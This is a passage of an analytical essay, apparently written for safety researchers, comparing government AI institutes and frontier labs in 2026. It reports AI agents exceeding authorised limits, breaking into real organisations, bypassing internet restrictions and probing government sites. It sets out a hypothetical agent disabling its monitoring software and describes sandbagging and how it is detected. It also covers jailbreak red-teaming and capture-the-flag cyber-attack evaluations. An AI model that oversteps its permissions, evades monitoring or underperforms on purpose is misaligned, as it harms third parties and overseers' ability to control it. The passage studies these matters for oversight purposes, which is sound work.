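NIST's agreements also support testing in classified settings, although CAISI's main task is unclassified evaluation. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Classified testing is an attraction for researchers who study weapons risks, because judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct may require secrets that a lab's staff have no clearance to see. It is a drawback for researchers who want to discuss their results with colleagues elsewhere.

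Of the conditions CAISI's staff work under, their freedom to publish has worsened most. The executive order of June gave a new group work that some officials believed CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI would keep evaluating models inside the government but might no longer be able to share its findings with the public. In August the White House completed its framework for evaluating advanced models and chose to show the details only to participating companies, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A CAISI researcher could therefore test an American frontier model without being free to publish the result or the standard used. Assessing open-weight models is probably the safest work there for anyone who wants a publication record.

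AISI has more freedom to publish, but neither the institutes nor the labs suit someone who wants to publish everything they find about an unreleased model.

### The American restrictions of 2026

Most of AISI's best access comes from American companies, and in 2026 their government began to decide which foreigners could have their newest models.

One of the June restrictions had legal force. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, describes a block on releasing the company's latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic regained permission to release the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access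 to frontier AI*. AISI had apparently finished its early tests by then, since the government told the Lords in mid-June that it had used both models to identify risks in advance. Taken literally, the block would also have covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, and it is unclear how the company dealt with that. A job inside a lab may therefore not protect a safety researcher without an American passport from losing access to models.

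After the Commerce Department's ban, two White House offices, one run by the National Cyber Director and the other in charge of science policy, asked OpenAI to let only a few partners approved by the government use GPT-5.6, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. This was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch.

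On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations and, for the first time, left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Its announcement said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible (relayed in Greek from Politico's reporting in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*). Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

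On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That week Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted a senior American official, who explained that the firms were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners saw what the models could do to them.

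Some accounts describe the September restriction more strongly than the evidence supports. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a ban, and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) says the administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US. There was an export control in June, but the accounts of September describe only a request. A White House official had told CNBC over the summer that companies took part voluntarily and that the government did not approve releases. The companies could probably have legally refused, but Anthropic had a strong reason to comply because it had just spent weeks negotiating its way out of an export ban.

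It is also uncertain how much access AISI lost. The loss of Mythos 5.1 is undisputed. For the three models of 22 September, the evidence is Politico's report, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that neither company had replied to a request to confirm it. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on every new frontier model. The official's explanation fits if the policy was to let American testers go first and allies later. But later access may be worth very little, because if a lab launches its model the day after the American tests finish, the British start at the same time as everyone else.

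The Telegraph reported shortly before 12 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. On 12 October, almost six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, Narayan confirmed that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models. The evaluations followed work with developers and the American government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

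The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so this is weak evidence about whether AISI had received the models that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld. Narayan told reporters he was very confident of being able to test the latest generation. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

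A six-week gap does little harm to someone at AISI who spends several years studying how to oversee AI agents, but a great deal to someone whose job is to test one model before its launch. A CAISI evaluator would have lost nothing, because the policy put American government tests first, and most lab staff would have lost nothing either.

### Evaluators inside the labs

While AISI was waiting for Mythos 5.1, the labs were promising other outsiders more access than either institute has had. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company does what it claims in training, deployment and safeguards, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment during training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam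 Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The voluntary accord Trump presented to technology executives in late September also encouraged companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Amodei thinks a company that goes first can get its competitors to follow. In his November follow-up, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those firms then take an interest in the practices. Altman's quick agreement fits this account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi grants that the mechanism works but considers even Anthropic's standards, which rivals would be copying, woefully inadequate.

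State institutes do not seem to be among the evaluators. The groups that CNBC names are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, small organisations in a field made up mostly of non-profits. On 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street, Burnham offered the companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models, which suggests that AISI's staff were not already working inside Anthropic. Bringing them in would also be awkward, because an American company would have to let employees of a foreign government into its training systems only weeks after the White House had objected to their testing a finished model. CAISI would not have that difficulty, but nobody has announced such a role for it.

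According to CNBC, it was still undecided in October who would pay the scheme's evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, attributed the difficulty largely to money, since evaluators need a source of income. If the labs pay them, the evaluators will depend on the companies they are checking, much as AISI depends on the labs for models.

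Two of the people OpenAI dismissed that autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Public statements don't show who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which matters because even evaluators with company badges rely on employees to tell them which documents are worth reading.

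If the labs keep these promises, a researcher at METR could see more of a frontier model than one at AISI while remaining independent of the company, at least formally. Someone considering an institute mainly for its combination of access and independence should find out what terms the non-profits have obtained before accepting an offer.

### A researcher who needs the weights

A researcher may want to know whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. With ordinary access, she can rephrase the questions in many ways and look for suspicious patterns of failure. But a low score remains ambiguous, because a model that can't do the task and one that is sandbagging may give the same wrong answers.

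With the weights, a researcher can also record the model's activations when it answers honestly and when she has told it to answer badly, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the difference in new answers. Or she can train the model a little further on correct solutions. A model that lacks the ability should improve slowly, while one that had it but was answering badly may jump to a high score after a few examples.

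Researchers at AISI have tried methods like these. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues describe an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Further training on the task brought out the models' full ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been underperforming, so it worked better for measuring ability than for detecting deliberate underperformance. The researchers did not need a lab's permission because they used open-weight models.

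A researcher at AISI could not run an experiment that requires the weights of the newest Claude or GPT model without the company's help. The company could run her code on its own machines and send back the results, but then it would control the experiment, and she would hear of a bad result only from people with a stake in it. She could also work on the company's premises, as embedded evaluators are meant to do. Labs have a serious reason for refusing to hand over a copy of the weights, because anyone who steals them has the whole model and can strip out its safeguards, and each additional copy gives thieves another place to try.

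*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so that they can help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Jailbreaks are a poor example, because AISI's red team already finds them by sending a model prompts and reading its replies. The argument is much stronger for sandbagging and hidden goals, where testers can't trust the model's outward behaviour.

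A researcher whose question concerns a particular frontier model should probably go to the lab that makes it. If she wants to develop a method, AISI may be just as good, since she can test the method on open-weight models and publish it. The method might not work on larger closed models, though, and she would need a collaborator at a lab to find out.

### A danger that arises inside the company

Suppose a lab finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in June. Between those months, hundreds of copies write code and run experiments for the next model. One copy turns off the monitoring software because it slows the copy's work. The public has not used the model yet, so no customer could notice.

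In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, AISI wrote that the trend of companies using AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that in each of the summer's incidents, operators had left an agent to work for hours or days with little or no human involvement, and the agent alone had decided how to go about the task.

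Voluntary agreements don't address this danger well because they are organised around release. AISI might receive the model in May, two months after the risk began. Even a tester who had it in March would study its behaviour in AISI's simulated networks, and would not see which of the company's systems the copies can reach or who reads their logs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among its ten gaps, separately from the gap on access to models. A right to test models would not close the gap in internal controls. CAISI comes somewhat closer because it has evaluated leading models before their release, but evaluating a model doesn't involve inspecting the company that runs it.

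A safety researcher at a frontier lab can read its logs, ask why an agent has permission to change the monitoring software, and argue the same afternoon for taking that permission away. That is a large advantage, but the summer's events suggest it is easy to overrate. OpenAI's own staff overlooked its agents' message board for days before the attack on Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says in Muncaster that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. Access to the logs helps only if someone reads them or builds a tool to read them, and if managers let that person interrupt the work.

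Narayan lists AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that have reported incidents with their own agents, so AISI's staff have first-hand experience of the problem of containing an agent. An AISI researcher who worries about labs' internal use of their models can develop methods for monitoring agents and test them on the agents AISI runs. Each lab then decides whether to apply those methods to the copies of its model that are writing the next one.

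## Influence without legal force

An institute has influence when it changes a decision that somebody else has the right to make. Influence is harder to establish than a legal power, which can be looked up in a statute. A company that repairs a fault after a government test might soon have found the fault itself, and a minister who acts on a report may have wanted to act before reading it. Judging a claimed success therefore requires estimating what would probably have happened without the institute.

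AISI and CAISI can have influence by getting labs to fix their models, prompting governments to act, and informing the public. The evidence is strongest for the fixes, although they are the smallest changes.

### Repairs to models and safeguards

In 2025 CAISI staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Their demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement. Starting in May of that year, AISI staff also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by attacking them, working in weekly cycles with tools that OpenAI does not release.

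The flaws seem to have been easy to fix, since the repair took one day, but hard to find, since OpenAI's own security engineers had missed both. Without CAISI, those engineers or another researcher might have found the flaws later, or an attacker might have found them first. CAISI therefore probably led to an earlier repair, which matters because most of the value of finding a flaw that lets attackers in comes from finding it early.

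*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the institutes' work with Anthropic began as consultation and grew into access to the company's systems at various stages of development. The findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The article also explains that when Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing in September 2026, AISI missed the weeks when the company could change the safeguards before anyone used the model, though testers can still find problems after launch.

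These accounts come from organizations with something to gain, since labs want to look cooperative and institutes want to look useful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's post appeared on the same day, and AISI welcomed both. Still, CAISI could easily have contradicted OpenAI's account if OpenAI had misstated the number of flaws or the time it took to fix them.

It is harder to assess how much AISI has improved safeguards across the industry. Between one generation of models and the next, the time its red team needed to find a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, an increase of roughly 40 times, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025. The team still found a way around the safeguards of every system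 it tested. The labs' own staff built the stronger safeguards, and the labs had their own reasons to want them, so AISI can claim only part of the improvement. The department noted that protection still varied between companies, but it did not check whether those that worked most closely with AISI had improved fastest, which would be good evidence for its influence.

All these repairs required little sacrifice from the labs. Closing a security hole takes some engineering time but leaves the company with a better product. Delaying a launch or giving up a profitable feature because an institute objected would be a much stronger sign of influence, but no lab did so in these cases.

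### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's best-known work is its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag" that proves it got in. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

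Each of those challenges tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to chain many steps together across several machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The 32-step corporate attack described earlier, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", runs from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

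The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers told the model to attack and gave it network access. No defenders were watching, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial ones.

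A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The newer version's results on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, are better evidence that it had improved. Someone who tests only the version a lab sends before launch can therefore underestimate what the same model will do a few weeks later.

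### What officials did with the result

On 15 April, two days after AISI published its first findings, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) relied on AISI's test for its claim that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attack than any other model the institute had assessed. The letter asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, obtain a government-backed security certificate, and sign up for warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency.

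On 21 April Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, cited the same evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). She told them to assess the risks from frontier models and take action "in line with your security duties". Those duties are legal, so AISI's finding reached the operators with a force that AISI itself doesn't have. But the pressure fell entirely on the possible victims of an attack, and neither letter included any request to Anthropic.

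Officials mostly left out AISI's caveats. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it covered only the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability. The set of tasks was narrow, and only six would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI said in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded this trend, so the ministers may have had a newer estimate. Black, on the other hand, described Mythos as only "incrementally" more capable than earlier models. Researchers at AISI can expect officials to present their results as stronger or weaker depending on the point they want to make.

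Officials would have heard about Mythos without AISI, because Anthropic had announced the danger itself. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority warned in a joint statement on the FCA website that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do. They did not mention AISI, and their claim is stronger than a result from undefended networks can support.

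Without AISI, ministers would probably still have written to businesses that April, but they would have had only Anthropic's word for what its model could do, and a company has commercial reasons to make its product sound formidable. AISI, the only foreign government body with access to the model, gave them an independent check. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Kendall later said the evaluation had interested other countries in working with AISI. She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners.

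### The letter to the prime minister

In a letter dated 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained highly uncertain about this (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times, they also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, reports that they added that signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had started.

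Burnham responded the next day at the Liaison Committee, made up of the Commons select committee chairs. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. The compact would commit countries to keeping people in control of AI, making developers disclose risks and incidents, letting independent experts check the developers' precautions, and using the technology for public benefit. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street.

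Few research organisations get such a response from a head of government, but its speed suggests that the letter was not the main cause, because a Cabinet committee and plans for a G20 presidency take time to prepare. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham believed that the attackers had used AI tools. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Labour government was also under pressure from MPs, who had debated the risks of AI on 19 November in a session led by Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

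According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office in July.

Most likely, the attack made AI urgent for the prime minister and AISI shaped what he said about it. He read the letter's central conclusion to the MPs. ITPro traces his remarks to AISI's measurements of how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks, so the institute's years of testing seem to be why he listened to its directors on a much larger question.

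AISI is also poorly placed to test that larger question, since its staff are not known to be able to see how labs use their own models. The directors must have relied heavily on what the companies disclose, which may be why they stressed their uncertainty.

The standards may turn out to be the most useful result for AISI's researchers. Whoever writes the first draft of a technical standard usually settles many of its details, because most governments lack the staff to write a rival draft. But other countries still have to agree to it. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), and most of the companies the standards concern are American.

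### The public record

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 changed the impression, left by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, that a single company had built an exceptionally dangerous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the two models performed at a similar level, and that AISI saw hacking skill as an increasingly common by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If AISI is right, a government can't contain the danger by restricting one model, because other labs will reach the same level without aiming for it.

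The results also helped to settle an argument about hype. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and others pointed out that GPT-5.5 had launched without causing a catastrophe. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, set out to collect all the public evidence. AISI had confirmed part of Anthropic's claim and had clearly stated the limits of its own tests. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, took the evaluation as support for a position between hype and dismissal.

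Some of this evidence would exist without AISI. METR measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and AISI calculates from METR's data that this length has doubled about every four months since late 2024, close to AISI's own result for cyber tasks. Any capable group could also test GPT-5.5 once customers had access to it, but only organisations chosen by Anthropic could use Mythos Preview. AISI therefore adds most to the public record when a model is not generally available, which is also when it depends most on the lab's willingness to give it access.

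AISI's tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the narrow cyber set on every attempt, even under the token limit AISI imposes to keep models comparable. Once a model solves every task, the test can't measure how much better the next one is. AISI plans to build cyber ranges with active defenders, which should be harder and more like a real company's network. Building them would suit a researcher who wants her work to be used, since officials and the press rely on AISI's measurements.

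An institute that depends on being heard needs to be available, and AISI sometimes has not been. In September 2026 a committee of MPs complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had received no confirmation for almost two months. According to the committee's letter on the UK Parliament website, AISI then proposed a date during the recess for party conferences. The committee said it needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. Technical staff may not have known about the delay, but they lost a chance to inform the people who propose new laws.

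### When the tests themselves go wrong

Institutes can also create risks. On 3 August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that AI agents had gone beyond what the testers had authorised in some runs of a routine cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI, the evaluation began on 25 July, used models from OpenAI and another lab, and took place in controlled ranges that imitate real networks.

Tests of this kind are risky by design because testers tell a model to attack, often with its safeguards reduced. Confining the model too tightly may cause testers to miss its most dangerous abilities, but confining it too loosely may let it do harm. Government institutes face this trade-off too. An institute with many evaluations to run and a few days for each is probably more tempted to cut corners than a lab that can spend months on one model.

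AISI at least reported the problem to the company. In response, OpenAI proposed common rules for monitoring and stopping such tests and for reporting incidents, and said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to work on them. A researcher who can design safe tests might have considerable influence at AISI, because the labs need the same methods. But a second incident could make labs less willing to hand over models with their safeguards removed, and would give any lab that wanted to refuse a test a defensible reason.

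### What insiders brought about in 2026

The case for working at a lab is that insiders can affect decisions that cost the company money. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026, though the role of safety staff in them varied.

In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators had authorised. No institute can point to anything comparable, because the company cancelled the launch based on evidence that only its employees had.

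OpenAI's staff demonstrably produced that evidence, but it is much less clear that they persuaded reluctant executives. Executives may have needed little persuading, because the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and another release that ended in an incident would have been very damaging. AISI might also have found the fault, because it usually tests OpenAI's models before launch and had seen agents exceed their limits that summer. But AISI would have found it later, when cancelling a release is more expensive, and could only have advised the company to wait.

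The training pauses look more like reactions to accidents. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI's safety staff can't claim to have caused the pause by spotting the danger first. The company also tightened its security, partly by using AI models to search its own systems for paths an attacker might take, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

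In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, connected the pause to an agent that had got round a restriction on internet access during training, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. Safety staff may have recommended the pause, and they probably helped decide what has to change before training resumes, but neither account shows that they caused it.

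Anthropic's pause has a similar history. At the end of July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Staff probably carried out the review that found the breaches, but the company would have had trouble continuing as before once it had disclosed them. *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI*, in Polish Express, also mentions that Anthropic was delaying its next model for safety checks in late November, but a passing remark is too little evidence to support an argument.

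Employees have also tried to influence their companies publicly. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories clearly prompted the endorsements. But endorsing a letter requires little of a company, and given how many people signed, many of them probably worked outside the safety teams.

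Some researchers have spoken out as individuals. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of not acting responsibly. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that Burnham, when then questioned in the Commons, said AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty. Hubinger and Coxon drew attention to the issue that AISI's directors raised privately two months later, and they could speak much more bluntly than civil servants. But their statements gave Burnham no specific task to assign, whereas AISI's letter led to it being given standards to write.

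Public evidence probably understates what lab staff achieve. When CAISI finds a flaw in an OpenAI product, both organisations know about it and at least one has a reason to publicise it, whereas nobody announces that an OpenAI researcher persuaded a colleague to drop a risky training method. But warnings that executives overruled are just as hard to see, and former employees are often the only people willing to describe them. Someone with an offer from a lab could ask the team for an example of its findings delaying a launch, and who in the company argued against the delay.

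## The mission and its changes of name

The warning about losing control of AI that Burnham read to MPs came from an institute whose name no longer mentions safety. How much that should concern a researcher depends on whether the institute's official remit and research programme changed too, since each can change without the others. CAISI got a new title in the autumn of 2026 but kept its old tasks almost word for word. AISI's name and remit both changed in February 2025, but most of its research continued.

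| Date | Old name | New name | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce (UK) | Frontier AI Taskforce | Focus on risks from the most capable models |
| November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce (UK) | AI Safety Institute | A lasting body to test advanced models |
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Focus on serious risks with security implications |
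| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | An end to "censorship and regulations" |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI |
| By 12 October 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | A presidential order to stop saying "AI" |

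### Four names in Britain

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to make foundation models (large models that other software builds on) safe and reliable and to keep Britain competitive in them. By 7 September, when it published its first progress report, it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was concentrating on risk. According to the AI Security Institute's list of its posts, the taskforce had by then spent 11 weeks recruiting, and its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November.

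Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also mentioned keeping the democratic world's lead in AI.

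The government also said that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Fortune (2025). GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* mentions a new team to study criminal misuse. Yet Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle's claim is compatible with dropping bias only if AISI had done very little work on it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, implied roughly this when he told reporters that it had focused on security from the start.

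Hogarth was mostly right. The tests the institute described in May 2024, nine months before the change, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards. But its early demonstrations had also covered bias, for instance in a chatbot's careers advice, so the government did rule out a subject that staff had begun to study.

### Three names in Washington

The American institute began in November 2023 under Biden's executive order. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its original aims as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium on responsible development. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship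 and regulations" had been justified as national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is a strange reason to change an institute that never had the power to censor or regulate anyone, and it reads more like an objection to the previous government than to the institute's staff.

The third name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in letters, reports and policy papers. The stated reason, in the full text published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that the old term no longer does justice to what the technology can do. The newspaper itself attributes the change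 to polling, since 71 percent of Americans in a recent survey wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

The order doesn't mention CAISI or specify who should choose new titles. NIST edited *Super intelligence* (2017), its main page on the subject, on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. CAISI had its new name by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used it. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Somebody at NIST or the Commerce Department evidently wrote a new title instead, probably to stay close to the familiar initials.

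For now the order changes no one's duties. It defines SI as whatever existing law already counts as artificial intelligence, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. This probably includes spam filters. Safety researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a CAISI employee who wants to warn the rest of the government about such a system no longer has a distinct official term for it. Existing contracts are unchanged, presumably including the agreements with the five labs.

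The name could still change CAISI's remit. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a legal definition of SI and amendments to existing statutes. Mondaq expects the proposal to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress wrote a definition that covered only the most capable systems, CAISI's work would narrow to those systems, which might suit safety researchers well.

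The Pentagon has renamed its own AI office under the same order. It says existing programmes and partnerships will continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### The international network

Bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". The network has since dropped "safety" from its name too.

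A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to a Monday in early December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and says Britain would coordinate the group.

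Here the new name does describe the work. In July 2025, before the change, the members jointly tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks. They have continued to compare methods since then, and after a meeting in Seoul they published a best-practice document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. A researcher who cares about how to test a model loses nothing by the change. But the new name no longer commits the members to any view of what the tests are for, so a government that wants to use the results mainly to sell its own models can belong as easily as one that worries about catastrophe.

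### The remits compared

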